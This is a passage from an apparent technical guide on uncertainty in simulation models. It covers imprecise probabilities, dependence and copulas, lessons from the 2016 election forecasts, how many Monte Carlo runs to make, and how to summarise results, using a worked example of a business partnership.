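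Boxes also need much more computing. Twenty such inputs with only five slices each give about 95 trillion combinations, and the analyst must find the highest and lowest result within every one. Iskandar suggests ways to examine only some of them, but it is not yet known how much accuracy this loses. The bounds also do not cover structural uncertainty.

Few practitioners use these methods. Kutej and Rass (2026), in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, drew on about 370 publications and found that ordinary probabilistic methods still predominate. They left probability boxes and robust decision making out of their classification because the two only partly matched the paper's focus on everyday risk management.

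### Choosing without agreeing on a distribution

In a scenario sweep, the analyst runs the model at several values of each input and reports every result, without assigning probabilities to the inputs. Gürsoy and Badur did this when they tried five network coefficients from 0 to 2. The method works well for one or two inputs. But ten inputs with five values each give almost ten million combinations, and a reader can't tell which deserve attention.

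A sweep is more useful when there is a decision to make. Suppose the business partners can rent an office year by year, sign an ordinary five-year lease, or sign a five-year lease with a break clause, which lets them leave early for a fee. Compared with yearly renting, the ordinary lease saves $20,000 if the partnership lasts five years and costs $30,000 more if it doesn't. The lease with a break clause saves $12,000 if the partnership lasts and costs $8,000 more if it doesn't. The table gives the average gain over yearly renting under four assumptions about d, with r uniform as before.

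| Assumption about d | Mean survival | Ordinary lease | Lease with break clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 49.0% | −$5,500 | $1,800 |
| Uniform yearly chance | 65.5% | $2,700 | $5,100 |
| Uniform gap between disputes | 75.1% | $7,500 | $7,000 |
| Always 0.1 | 86.1% | $13,100 | $9,200 |

The two uniform distributions lead to different choices of lease. The partners would do better with the ordinary lease only if mean survival exceeded 73.3%, and the expert's range includes values above and below that.

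Iskandar describes several rules for such cases. Under interval dominance, one option beats another if its worst average is better than the other's best. The lease with a break clause beats yearly renting by this rule, since it gains at least $1,800, but neither lease dominates the other. Maximality compares the options under each possible distribution in turn, and the same two leases remain. A cautious analyst can instead choose the option with the best worst case, which is the lease with the break clause. Another rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the amount by which a choice falls short of the best one available. The ordinary lease could fall short by $7,300 and the lease with the break clause by at most $3,800, so the lease with the break clause is also the choice under this rule.

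The partners can therefore choose sensibly without deciding how likely each value of d is. They give up some expected profit if they are a stable pair, and they learn nothing about how likely they are to break up. A Bayesian would add that anyone who signs the ordinary lease to maximise expected profit is acting as if mean survival were above 73.3%, and might as well state that assumption and defend it.

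The worst-case rule also depends heavily on the limits of the range. If the expert had set the upper limit of d at 0.8 instead of 0.5, mean survival in the worst case would be 34.0%, and the lease with a break clause would lose $1,200 on average. The best choice under the rule would then be to rent year by year. An analyst who does not invent a distribution therefore still needs evidence for the upper limit.

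## Inputs that vary together

Every partnership calculation so far has drawn the dispute chance d and the repair chance r independently, so a pair that quarrels every other year is as likely as any other pair to be excellent at making up. Few mediators would believe that, because bad temper or distrust can both start a quarrel and keep it going. Two inputs are dependent when knowing one changes the probabilities of the other.

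PetroWiki's *Challenges with probabilistic models*, a guide for petroleum engineers, gives the test that an expert should accept every run as possible. Drawing inputs separately often produces runs that fail this test. For example, d and r both fall in the top quarter of their ranges in one run out of sixteen, but hardly any real partnerships would be like that if quarrelsome pairs are bad at making up.

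Separate draws also tend to make the outcome range too narrow. Take the sum of ten inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1. If they are independent, high values in a run mostly offset low ones, and the central 95% of sums runs from about 3.2 to 6.8. If all ten rise and fall together, nothing offsets anything, and the range runs from 0.25 to 9.75. Weak dependence matters too when there are many inputs. For n inputs with the same variance σ² and a correlation ρ between every pair, the variance of the sum is

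nσ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If a model adds ten inputs with equal variances and a correlation of only 0.2 between each pair, the variance of the total is 2.8 times what it would be under independence, and the standard deviation is 67% larger. Drawing the inputs separately therefore understates the uncertainty. But if one partner's income rises whenever the other's falls, separate draws make their joint income look more uncertain than it is.

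### Partners who quarrel most and repair least

If the dependence in the partnership is perfect, the more disputes a pair has, the worse it is at repairing them. One random number u between 0 and 1 then sets both inputs, with d = 0.1 + 0.4u and r = 1.0 − 0.6u. The chance of lasting five years falls below 50% once u exceeds 0.62, where d is about 0.35 and r about 0.63. The benchmark figure therefore rises from 25.7% to 38.0%, although neither input's range has changed.

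The average yearly chance of ending also rises, from 0.09 to 0.11, and mean survival falls from 65.5% to 61.1%. The average rises because the yearly chance of ending is a product, d(1 − r). According to PetroWiki, positive correlation widens the range of results for both sums and products, but raises the mean only for products.

An expert might instead say that pairs who argue often are better at making up, since they may have had a lot of practice, and that a pair that never argues may not survive its first serious dispute. If the most quarrelsome pairs are the best at repair, the yearly chance of ending never exceeds 0.094 and no draw has worse than even odds. The expert's two ranges are therefore compatible with benchmark figures of both 0% and 38.0%, so the analyst has to ask whether pairs that argue more are better or worse at repair.

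### One hundred partnerships

Dependence can also arise between cases. A bank that lends to 100 two-owner firms needs to know whether each firm has its own d and r or all the firms share one unknown pair of values.

If each firm has its own values, the computer draws a new pair for every firm. Each firm then has a 65.5% chance of surviving, independently of the others, so the number of survivors has a variance of 100 × 0.655 × 0.345, or 22.6, and a standard deviation of about 4.8. Some firms turn out worse than average and others better, and the differences largely cancel.

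If all the firms share one pair, the computer draws d and r once per run and applies them to all 100, so an unlucky draw lowers every firm's chance of survival. Chance variation within a run contributes 18 to the variance, and uncertainty about the shared survival chance contributes 436, which gives a standard deviation of about 21.3 survivors. Sharing the values leaves the mean unchanged but raises the chance that fewer than half the firms survive from about 1 in 2,000 with separate values to about 1 in 4.

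Lending to more firms reduces the standard deviation much only if the values are separate. With 1,000 firms, it falls from 4.8% to 1.5% of the firms if the values are separate, but only from 21.3% to 20.9% if they are shared.

The two simulations use the same input distributions, so the analyst has to ask whether the expert's range describes differences between firms or uncertainty about firms in general. Usually it describes some of both. A nested simulation can represent both by drawing the general level once per outer run and then drawing each firm's values around it.

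Nuclear engineers have the same problem with identical parts. If they are unsure of the failure rate for a type of valve and it turns out to be higher than expected, it is higher for every valve of that type. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, calls this the state-of-knowledge correlation and tells analysts to include it or show that it is negligible. It matters most for backups, which protect a plant only if they don't fail together. For two of the bank's firms, the chance that both break up is 11.9% when they have separate input values and 16.3% when they share the same ones.

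### Modelling the common cause

The most informative way to include dependence is to model what produces it. Suppose half of two-owner firms are short of money. In those firms, d lies between 0.3 and 0.5 and r between 0.4 and 0.7. In the others, d lies between 0.1 and 0.3 and r between 0.7 and 1.0. Within each group, the computer draws d and r independently and uniformly. Across all the firms, d and r keep their original distributions.

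The benchmark figure is now 43.7%, which includes 87% of the firms that are short of money and none of the others. It is higher than the 38.0% under perfect dependence because some of the lowest repair chances now go to pairs that quarrel only moderately, pushing their odds below even, rather than to pairs that would have had poor odds anyway.

For longer chains of causes, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, describe Bayesian networks. These are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, and each effect has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. The diagram shows readers what the analyst assumed, but Touzet and colleagues warn that it is itself a strong assumption and hard to validate. The expert also has to supply more numbers, such as how many firms are short of money, and the diagram leaves out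 any common cause that nobody thought of.

### Rank correlation and copulas

An analyst who can't name the cause can still impose a correlation. Rank correlation compares the order of the values instead of the values themselves. It is 1 if ranking the runs by d gives the same order as ranking them by r, and −1 if it gives the reverse order. In *Risk Methodology for Geologic Disposal of Radioactive Waste*, Iman and Conover introduced a widely used method of imposing a rank correlation. The computer first draws the values of d and r separately. It then generates two columns of artificial scores with the desired correlation, and rearranges the d values to follow the order of the first column and the r values to follow the second. SAS's *Simulate correlated variables by using the Iman-Conover transformation* (2021) explains that each input keeps its own distribution because its values are only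 reordered.

With several inputs, the correlations must also be compatible. If A has a correlation of 0.9 with both B and C, the correlation between B and C can't be below 0.62. According to *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004), early versions of the simulation program @Risk didn't check for this and would have given nonsensical results for impossible combinations.

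Their main objection is that a correlation doesn't determine how two inputs are related. A complete description requires a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one. Given a percentile for each input, it gives the probability that both inputs are at or below their percentiles. If the inputs are independent, the chance that both are in their lowest tenth is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If they rise and fall together perfectly, the chance is 10%. Many copulas lie between these extremes, and an analyst who enters a correlation into a simulation program gets one of them, usually without being told which.

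The Gaussian copula, a common choice, gives inputs the same dependence as two correlated normal variables. The table compares it with other relations that leave the individual distributions of d and r unchanged.

| Relation between disputes and repair | Rank correlation of d and r | Draws with worse than even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Most quarrelsome pairs repair best | 1 | 0% |
| Independent | 0 | 25.7% |
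| Even mix of the two perfect relations | 0 | 19.0% |
| Gaussian copula | −0.75 | 35.5% |
| Shortage of money as common cause | −0.75 | 43.7% |
| Most quarrelsome pairs repair worst | −1 | 38.0% |

A correlation of zero can give a benchmark figure of 25.7% or 19.0%, and a correlation of −0.75 can give 35.5% or 43.7%. Analysts often test their assumptions by trying a range of correlations, which with the Gaussian copula would give figures from 0% to 38.0% and miss the common-cause model. The true maximum is 56.9%. It occurs when the 56.9% of pairs with the most disputes also have the lowest repair chances, but within that group repair chances rise with the number of disputes. Every pair in the group then has a chance of about 40% to 50% of lasting five years.

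Copulas differ most in their joint extremes, the cases where several inputs take very bad values at once. If two inputs are joined by a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.5 and one is in its worst tenth, the other has a 32% chance of being in its worst tenth too. That chance falls to 13% for the worst hundredth and 5% for the worst thousandth, and it approaches zero for still more extreme values. In another family, the t-copulas, it doesn't approach zero. With the same correlation and four degrees of freedom (a setting that controls how often extremes coincide), it stays above 25% however extreme the values are. A few dozen observations can't show which copula is right, because they contain hardly any extreme cases. The choice matters in a relational system because a crisis that makes one partner unreasonable may do the same to the other, even if their moods are only loosely related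 in ordinary years.

### Asking experts about dependence

Mediators may be able to give a useful estimate of a correlation without being statisticians, although few could say whether it is −0.4 or −0.7. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) reports two experiments that compared six ways of asking about dependence and found that asking directly for a correlation was reasonable.

A conditional question is closer to an expert's experience. The analyst might ask, "If you learned that d was 0.46 for these partners, what would your median for r be?" Suppose the expert lowers it from 0.70 to 0.52. Under the starting assumptions, 0.46 is the 90th percentile of d and 0.52 is the 20th percentile of r. On a bell curve, the 90th percentile is 1.28 standard deviations above the middle and the 20th is 0.84 below it, so the Gaussian copula that matches this answer has a correlation of −0.84/1.28, or −0.66.

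*Prior Elicitation for Generalised Linear Models and Extensions* (2023) extends this to many quantities with a vine copula, which builds a joint distribution from pairs. The expert is given a supposed value for the first quantity and gives new medians for all the others, then is given a value for the second as well, and so on. In this order, experts never have to set aside a value they were given earlier. Ten quantities require 45 conditional medians. To shorten the session, the analyst can stop after a few rounds and assume there is no further dependence.

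A median describes the middle of a distribution, so even 45 of them give no direct information about joint extremes. The analyst's choice of copula supplies it instead. Analysts can ask experts about joint extremes directly, but experts have seldom seen any. *Detecting and modeling worst-case dependence structures between random inputs* (2018) found that expert knowledge was difficult to use in any form beyond simple measures of association, partly because there was no good way to show people what a joint distribution implies. It instead proposes a computer search for the dependence that gives the worst result, though the search can miss it.

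Iskandar recommends bounds when no copula is defensible. The bounds are the lowest and highest results across all the ways of pairing the inputs that keep their separate distributions unchanged. In the animal-inspection example, the upper limit on the chance of losing more than 3 million rose from 47.7% under independence to 52.5% when the dependence between the disease inputs and the test's accuracy was left open. Across eleven sets of assumptions about dependence, that limit never fell below 46.2%. Dependence mattered in that model, but much less than the vague input distributions did. In the partnership example, where the distributions are fixed, leaving dependence open widens the result from 25.7% to a range of 0% to 56.9%.

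### The 2016 US presidential forecasts

American presidential elections are decided state by state, so forecasters use polls to estimate each candidate's chance of winning each state, then combine the estimates. On the morning of the 2016 election, the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 21.1% chance in Michigan, 23.0% in Pennsylvania and 16.5% in Wisconsin, according to *Epic Fail?* in the statistics magazine *Chance*. Trump won all three states. If the results had been independent, the chance of this would have been 0.8%. With the strongest possible dependence, it would have been 16.5%, the smallest of the three individual chances.

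Polls in different states use similar methods, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction. The main forecasts of the 2016 US presidential election all had Hillary Clinton ahead, but they differed widely in how much shared error they included.

| Forecast | Clinton's chance | Treatment of shared polling error |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton Election Consortium | 98–99% | One error for all states, assumed to be small |
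| Reuters | 90% | Ignored |
| Votamatic | 88% | More trust in the polls than FiveThirtyEight had |
| FiveThirtyEight | 71% | Allowed for substantial shared error |

The description of the Reuters forecast comes from Quartz. FiveThirtyEight had not released its code, but *Not all forecasters got it wrong* (Simply Statistics, 2016) inferred that FiveThirtyEight's model included an overall bias affecting every state.

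The Princeton forecast is the most instructive, because it included shared error and still predicted a Clinton win with near certainty. In *All estimates point toward HRC>50% probability. What determines the exact number?*, published two days before the election, Wang (2016) explained the method. Clinton led by 2.6 points, meaning that all the polls would have had to move 2.6 points towards Trump to produce a tie. The other input was the likely size of the shared error on election day, which Wang set at 0.8 points, calling the choice "an exercise in judgment, to put it mildly".

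The forecast depended almost entirely on that judgement. Wang's formula gives Clinton about a 98% chance of winning if the typical error is 0.8 points, 95% if it is 1.1 points and 68% if it is 5 points. Wang accepted before the election that 1.1 points was more reasonable, but thought it improper to change the calculation so late. A 5-point error against the leading candidate in all the states had "no precedent" in the data. Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* reports that the average error across the states was 5 points in Trump's favour.

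Wang had two kinds of evidence for a small error. One was the record of past elections, where the error had averaged 0.6 points, but the record covered only six elections. The other was the movement of Clinton's lead during the campaign, which Wang said would automatically show the effect of errors shared by all the states. But it could only show errors that changed over time. If every poll missed the same voters every week, the lead would be wrong by a constant amount, and its movement would not show the error.

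Politicalbetting's *Anatomy of an Error* (2020) blames such a constant fault, saying that polls included too few white voters without a college education. Trump beat the final forecast by just over 6 points in Wisconsin and over 4 in Michigan and Pennsylvania, while Clinton beat it in over a dozen other states. The errors therefore varied with the make-up of each state's population. A model could reproduce this pattern by treating education as a common cause, but not by moving all states by the same amount. Votamatic also suspected that undecided voters had moved to Trump late, and found that removing the two largest polling firms made no meaningful difference. Andrew Gelman's blog (2016) questions whether many Trump supporters had hidden their views, because Trump beat the polls by most in states such as West Virginia, where few people would have been embarrassed to support him.

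Different sources of evidence can share errors too. Gelman and a colleague used early-voting figures to update a forecast that already allowed for correlated errors between states. The polls and the early votes both favoured Clinton, which gave the two forecasters "a false feeling of near-certainty", as Gelman put it in *Election forecasting updating error* (2016). They ignored correlations within the early-voting data and so counted much the same information several times.

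Allowing for more shared error would not have led anyone to predict a Trump victory. Votamatic points out that every poll-based model had the same most likely outcome, with Clinton winning the same states, and that FiveThirtyEight's differed only in giving a less certain forecast. One election is limited evidence about a probability. Trump's victory was 15 to 30 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under Princeton's, which is a strong reason to prefer FiveThirtyEight's, but only about 2.4 times as likely as under Votamatic's. Quanta Magazine (2016) credits FiveThirtyEight with some protection against shared errors, but criticises it for publishing a chance to one decimal place (71.4%) when a slightly different assumption about those errors could change the result a lot.

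FiveThirtyEight's 2020 model produced implausible combinations of extreme state results. *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020) examined the model's individual runs. In runs where Trump lost New Jersey, a safe Democratic state, his chance of winning neighbouring Pennsylvania was 13%. In the very few runs where he won New Jersey, it rose only to 39%. A Republican doing well enough to win New Jersey should almost certainly win a swing state like Pennsylvania. A model can produce runs where he wins the first but loses the second if it gives each state a large error of its own, because an extreme result in one state then has little connection to results elsewhere. The overall forecast doesn't reveal this problem, but an analyst can find it by picking out the runs in which one input or result is extreme and asking an expert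 whether the rest of each run makes sense.

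## How many runs to make and how to summarise them

Trump won New Jersey in very few of FiveThirtyEight's 2020 runs. He won Pennsylvania in 39% of those few, but a new set of runs could have given a quite different percentage. This is sampling error, the part of a simulation's error that comes from making a finite number of runs. An analyst can calculate sampling error and reduce it by making more runs, which isn't true of most of the errors described so far.

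### The sampling error of a share

Score each run of the partnership model 1 if the chance of lasting five years is below one half, and 0 if it isn't. If the true share of such runs is p, the score of a single run has a variance of p(1 − p). Variances of independent runs add up, so the total score over n runs has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing the total by n gives the share, and divides the variance by n², which leaves p(1 − p)/n. The square root of this is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the simulated share and the true one:

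√(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95% of simulations give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. For the benchmark figure of 25.7%, 1,000 runs give a standard error of 1.4 percentage points and a margin of error of 2.7 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. The table compares the benchmark with a rarer result, a survival chance below 20%, which occurs in 0.44% of draws.

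| Runs | Margin for survival below 50% (true share 25.7%) | Margin for survival below 20% (true share 0.44%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 points | 0.41 points |
| 10,000 | 0.9 points | 0.13 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.09 points | 0.013 points |

The rarer result has smaller margins in percentage points but much larger ones relative to its size. A thousand runs contain only four or five cases of it, and the margin is nearly as big as the figure itself. Reducing the margin to a tenth of the figure takes about 1,100 runs for the benchmark and about 87,000 for the rarer result. If an outcome never turns up in n runs, its probability under the model could still be as high as about 3/n, because n runs would miss an outcome with that probability about 5% of the time. The number of runs needed rises quickly as the allowed relative error shrinks. For one model of predators and prey, *SPSC* (2019) calculated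 that 3,600 runs were enough at conventional settings, but that an error of 0.5% required more than 7.2 million.

The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the individual results divided by √n. Law (2024), in *Twenty-Three Critical Pitfalls in Simulation Modeling and How to Avoid Them*, simulated ten separate days at an office with five clerks and one queue. The average wait was 10.4 minutes on the worst day and 1.8 on the best, although the days differed only in their random numbers. Simulating just one day could have produced either figure. The average over all ten days was 5.6 minutes, with a margin of error of 2.0 minutes. Reducing that margin to half a minute would require about 120 simulated days.

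### Deciding when to stop

Often the analyst doesn't know the standard deviation beforehand, or wants a percentile, for which the formula is more complicated. The usual solution is to run the simulation in batches and see how much the results vary between batches.

Each batch needs its own random seed. A computer's random numbers come from a fixed formula, and the seed is the number that starts it. *Agent-Based Modelling* (2020) explains that this lets a model behave randomly and still give reproducible results. Anyone with the seed can repeat a run exactly. But if the analyst forgets to change the seed, every batch comes out the same, so the result looks perfectly stable.

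JCGM (2008), an international guide to uncertainty in measurement, sets out a stopping procedure. Adapted to a single share, it goes like this:

1. Decide which digit should be reliable, and set the tolerance at half a unit of that digit. For a share in whole percentage points, the tolerance is 0.5 points.
2. Run a batch of 10,000 with a new seed and record the share. Then run another.
3. Calculate the standard deviation of the batch results and divide it by the square root of the number of batches.
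4. If twice this number is above the tolerance, run another batch and return to step 3. Otherwise stop, and calculate the share from all the runs together.

JCGM applies the test to the mean, the standard deviation and both ends of the reported range, and adds runs until all four pass. The ends usually take longest because fewer runs fall near them.

The procedure can stop too soon because two batches may agree by chance. For the benchmark figure, the first two batches differ by less than half a point about 58% of the time, and the procedure then stops with a true margin of 0.6 points. Burger, Nikolić and Panić (2022) found many premature stops when they tested adaptive procedures of this kind on a model of pressure measurement. Requiring at least ten batches before applying the test largely solves the problem and adds almost no time when a run takes a fraction of a second.

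### Spreading the draws evenly

Latin hypercube sampling is a more careful way to choose the draws, which is worthwhile when a run takes hours. It divides each input's distribution into as many equally probable intervals as there are runs and draws one value from each. With five runs of the partnership model, one value of d falls between 0.10 and 0.18, one between 0.18 and 0.26, and so on up to 0.50. The computer does the same for r between 0.4 and 1.0, then pairs the values at random, using each once. Five ordinary random draws of d would cover all five intervals only 3.8% of the time.

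*Latin Hypercube Sampling and the Propagation of Uncertainty* (Helton and Davis, 2002) describes how, in large samples with independent inputs, Latin hypercube sampling removes the sampling variance that comes from each input acting separately and leaves the variance that comes from their combination. For mean survival in the partnership, the separate effects of d and r account for about 95% of the variance, so 1,000 Latin hypercube runs are about as accurate as 20,000 ordinary ones. The benchmark figure gains much less, because whether the odds are worse than even depends heavily on the combination of d and r. For that figure, 1,000 Latin hypercube runs are about as accurate as 2,600 ordinary ones, and the margin falls from 2.7 points to 1.7.

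The runs in a Latin hypercube sample are no longer independent, so the formula for the standard error doesn't apply. Helton and Davis instead generate several complete samples with different seeds and compare the results. An analysis of a nuclear waste repository with 57 uncertain inputs used three samples of 100 runs each, which gave similar distributions. Putting a confidence level on a percentile is harder. According to *The use of latin hypercube sampling* (2012), this difficulty had kept the method out of many regulatory analyses until a newer technique made such confidence levels possible. Helton and Davis see little reason to use Latin hypercube sampling when a model runs quickly, as the partnership model does.

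### Nested simulation

The formula for S averages over chance, but most social models have no such formula, so the analyst has to simulate chance events as well as uncertain parameters. A nested simulation does this with two loops. The outer loop draws one value of d and one of r. The inner loop holds them fixed and simulates many partnerships year by year, with random disputes and repairs. Oracle's Crystal Ball software offers this as a two-dimensional simulation and lists the results of each inner loop separately.

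In each inner loop, the share of partnerships that survive estimates S for one pair of values of d and r. These shares differ from loop to loop mostly because the true values of d and r are unknown, while outcomes within a loop differ only by chance. If the analyst drew new values for every partnership and recorded only which ones survived, 34.5% would fail, but the analyst could not tell how much of that risk further study might resolve.

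A short inner loop overstates ignorance, because chance also moves the shares. The true standard deviation of S is 20.9 percentage points, but the standard deviation of the shares is 24.9 points with ten partnerships in each inner loop and 21.3 points with 100. An analyst can correct for this by estimating the variance due to chance and subtracting it from the variance of the shares.

Long inner loops also make the estimate of the overall average less precise for a given number of runs. An example epidemic model in GAMA, a platform for agent-based simulation, draws 100 sets of parameters and runs each 25 times, making 2,500 runs. In the partnership example, this design would estimate mean survival with a margin of 4.4 points. Using a different pair of d and r for each of the 2,500 runs would reduce the margin to 1.9. Repeating runs with the same parameters therefore helps an analyst separate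 the effect of chance from that of ignorance about the parameters, but it is wasteful if only the overall average matters.

### Two models of one epidemic

Ahmed, Greensmith and Aickelin built two models of the influenza epidemic that reached Sweden in 1889 (*Variance in System Dynamics and Agent Based Modelling*, 2013). Both had a population of 52,910 and divided people into susceptible, infected and recovered.

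The first model consisted of three equations for the number of people in each group. With fixed parameters, it always gives the same curve, so Ahmed and colleagues drew the length of the illness, the rate of contact and the rate of infection at random to get a spread of results. The second model was agent-based. Its parameters stayed fixed, and the randomness came from within the model, as infected people passed the disease to randomly chosen contacts in a network. A hundred runs took 9 seconds for the equations and 13 hours for the agent-based model.

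Ahmed and colleagues measured spread by calculating the interquartile range of the runs for each week and adding these ranges together.

| Source of randomness | Total spread |
|---|---|
| Contacts between agents | 16,050 |
| Length of illness | 10,223 |
| Rate of contact | 19,956 |
| Rate of infection | 26,452 |
| All three parameters | 36,569 |

The agent-based epidemics had similar shapes and peaks, and differed mainly in how long they took to get going. Varying the parameters changed how fast the disease spread and how high it peaked. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the agent-based model captured natural variation better, partly because its typical curve stayed consistent with the Swedish data, whereas the curve from varying all three parameters did not.

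That conclusion compares two different kinds of uncertainty. The agent-based runs show how much results vary by chance when the parameters are known exactly, while the other runs show how much they vary because the parameters aren't known. The second spread depends on how widely the modellers chose to vary each parameter. A single historical epidemic also can't show how much epidemics vary. A nested simulation with the agent-based model in the inner loop would cover both kinds of uncertainty, but 100 runs for each of 100 sets of parameters would have taken about 54 days on the same computer.

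### Repetitions in agent-based and network models

A hundred runs take 13 hours, so the number of repetitions needs some justification. *Agent-Based Modelling* says that no general formula gives the minimum number of runs, because it depends on the parameters, the period simulated and the structure of the model. Researchers have proposed several methods for estimating it.

The most direct way to decide how many runs to make is to choose an acceptable margin of error, make a few trial runs to estimate the standard deviation, and calculate how many runs will achieve that margin. Traffic engineers in Texas use this method. The Texas Department of Transportation's *Number of Simulation Runs* calls for enough runs, each with a different seed, that one unusual run hardly affects the average, and normally uses a 95% confidence level.

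A power calculation is more suitable for comparing two versions of a model. Power is the chance that a statistical test will detect a difference of a given size. Secchi and Seri reviewed agent-based studies in organisational research and found that most had too few runs, though some had too many. They recommend a power of at least 0.95 with a significance level of 0.01. Suppose mediation raises a partnership's chance of lasting five years from 62.4% to 67.4%. Detecting that difference at their standard takes about 3,200 simulated partnerships with mediation and the same number without.

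*Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analyses Methods for Agent-Based Mathematical Models* (2019) describes a method called consistency analysis. In its worked example, a model of cells with damaged DNA, the researchers made 20 groups of runs at each of five sizes (1, 5, 50, 100 and 300 runs) and compared groups of the same size. Groups of 100 differed little enough that the researchers based later averages on 100 runs. This test took 9,120 runs, which is worthwhile only if the researchers will use the model many times.

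Other methods track a statistic as runs accumulate and stop when it settles. A common choice is the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems* (2025) tracks together with the standard error. GAMA reports the number of repetitions at which one more run reduces either measure by less than a chosen threshold. These checks can mislead, because a steady coefficient of variation shows how widely the runs vary, but the average may still be too imprecise for the decision.

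Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026), in *When is Enough Enough?*, propose the Ω test as a single standard for all fields. The analyst starts with at least 30 runs, divides the variance of the outcome by its mean and multiplies by 100, then recalculates this figure after each further run. The analyst stops once the figure has changed by less than a threshold, Ω, for a fixed number of runs in a row. If the model has several outcomes, all of them must pass.

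The test usefully requires analysts to state a threshold in advance instead of picking a round number of runs. But its measure depends on the units. Recording waiting times in seconds instead of minutes multiplies it by 60, so the same model needs many more runs to meet the same Ω. Each new run also changes the variance less than the one before because it is a smaller part of the total. A small change is therefore weak evidence that little error remains, and Lofgren and colleagues go too far in saying that further runs will yield no more insight.

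Their criticism of significance tests on simulated data is stronger. Suppose a change in the partnership agreement raises five-year survival from 62.4% to 63.0%. With 1,000 runs of each version, a test would usually miss the difference. With a million of each, it would almost certainly detect it, although 0.6 points may be too small to matter. A significant result then mainly reflects the number of runs. Ritter suggests a better approach for models of human thinking, which is to treat a simulation as a theory rather than a set of data. The analyst should decide what size of effect matters and run the model until its predictions are stable to that degree.

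The same questions apply to simulations that use language models to represent people. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticises earlier studies for relying on a single run. It reports 30 runs of its own simulation of an online technology forum, each with a different seed and covering 30 days, and compares them with 30 periods from a real forum. Thirty runs can be enough to estimate an average that varies little between runs, such as the number of posts per day, but are too few to estimate the chance of a particular event, such as the forum splitting in two. If that happened in half the runs, the margin of error would be 18 percentage points either way.

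### More runs don't test the assumptions

A million runs of the partnership model estimate the benchmark figure to within 0.09 points. Assuming that every gap between disputes is equally likely, rather than every yearly chance of a dispute, lowers the figure by 16 points. More runs give a more precise estimate of what the assumptions imply, but no evidence that the assumptions are right. PBL lists forgetting this first among the typical pitfalls of Monte Carlo analysis, because the method doesn't test the model's structure and boundaries.

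A result printed as "25.7%, plus or minus 0.09" looks like a measurement, and a reader may take the sampling margin for the whole uncertainty. For the partnership, 10,000 runs are enough, and any further effort would be better spent questioning the mediator.

### Choosing a summary

After thousands of runs, the analyst has to summarise the results in a few numbers. In the partnership example, the mean chance of lasting five years is 65.5%. The median, 67.4%, is higher because the worst draws lie further from the middle than the best ones. The 5th percentile is 29% and the 95th is 96%, so nine draws in ten fall between those values.

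Which number to report depends on what the reader has to decide. A bank that lends to many separate firms can use the mean to estimate its losses, though it also needs to know whether the firms share the same unknown d and r. A partner deciding whether to sign a lease may care more about the chance of crossing a threshold, such as the 25.7% chance that the odds are worse than even. Equal means can also hide a difference that matters. Law compares two offices with three clerks each, one with a queue for each clerk and the other with a single queue. If customers switch to a clearly shorter queue, the average wait is the same in both offices, but waits vary less with a single queue.

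In relational systems, an average can describe an outcome that never happens. Suppose ten firms share a warehouse that costs $100,000 a year, split equally, and none of them can pay more than $12,000. Each firm has a 15% chance of leaving for reasons of its own, independently of the others. If one firm leaves, the other nine pay $11,111 each and stay. If two leave, the remaining eight would owe $12,500 each, so they leave too.

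| Firms left in the warehouse | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| 10 | 19.7% |
| 9 | 34.7% |
| 1 to 8 | 0% |
| 0 | 45.6% |

The best summary is that the warehouse empties in 46% of runs and keeps nine or ten firms in the rest. The mean is 5.1 firms, but no run ends with close to five. The standard deviation is 4.7, and the range of one standard deviation either side of the mean, from 0.4 to 9.8, excludes both the empty warehouse and the full one. The median of 9 is a possible outcome, but it would drop to 0 if each firm's chance of leaving were 18% instead of 15%.

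A histogram, which shows how many runs fall into each interval, would have revealed the problem, with one peak at 0 and another at 9 and 10. A box plot, which draws a box around the middle half of the results, would have hidden the gap between the peaks because the box would stretch from 0 to 9. Helton and Davis prefer cumulative curves, which show the share of runs at or below each value, and use box plots mainly to compare many results side by side. On a cumulative curve, the gap would appear as a flat stretch from 0 to 9.

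### Percentiles over time

Results that unfold over time are harder to summarise. The usual plot shows the median and a band of percentiles, calculated across all runs separately for each day. Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020), in *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles*, show that this can understate an epidemic's peak. They imagine an island where epidemiologists know everything about a virus except the date of its arrival. In every run, more than 4,000 people are infected at the peak. Because the peaks fall on different days, most runs are well below their peak on any given day, and the daily percentiles suggest a peak of only 2,000 to 3,000.

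The same thing happened in real forecasts. Juul and colleagues helped forecast Denmark's Covid-19 epidemic, using a model whose parameters came from the literature and from expert opinion. In 500 simulated curves of hospital admissions, 67% of the peaks lay above the 75th percentile for their day. A hospital manager who planned for that percentile would have had too few beds in most of the simulated epidemics. Ahmed and colleagues' agent-based epidemics also differed mainly in timing, so a late start showed up as a difference in size in their week-by-week measure of the spread between runs.

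Juul and colleagues propose ranking whole curves instead of the values on each day. In one version, the computer picks 50 curves at random, finds the area they span and gives a point to every curve that lies entirely inside it. After 100 rounds, the analyst plots the area spanned by the top-scoring half of the curves. The plot depends on the scoring method, and Juul and colleagues don't claim to know which method is best.

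They also propose counting the runs in which the event of interest occurs, which is simpler and often more useful. If half of the curves have at least 300 new patients a day for 20 days in a row, the model's estimated probability of that event is 50%. For a partnership simulated year by year, the analyst could count the runs with two serious disputes in consecutive years, which yearly averages would not show.

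### Wording and digits

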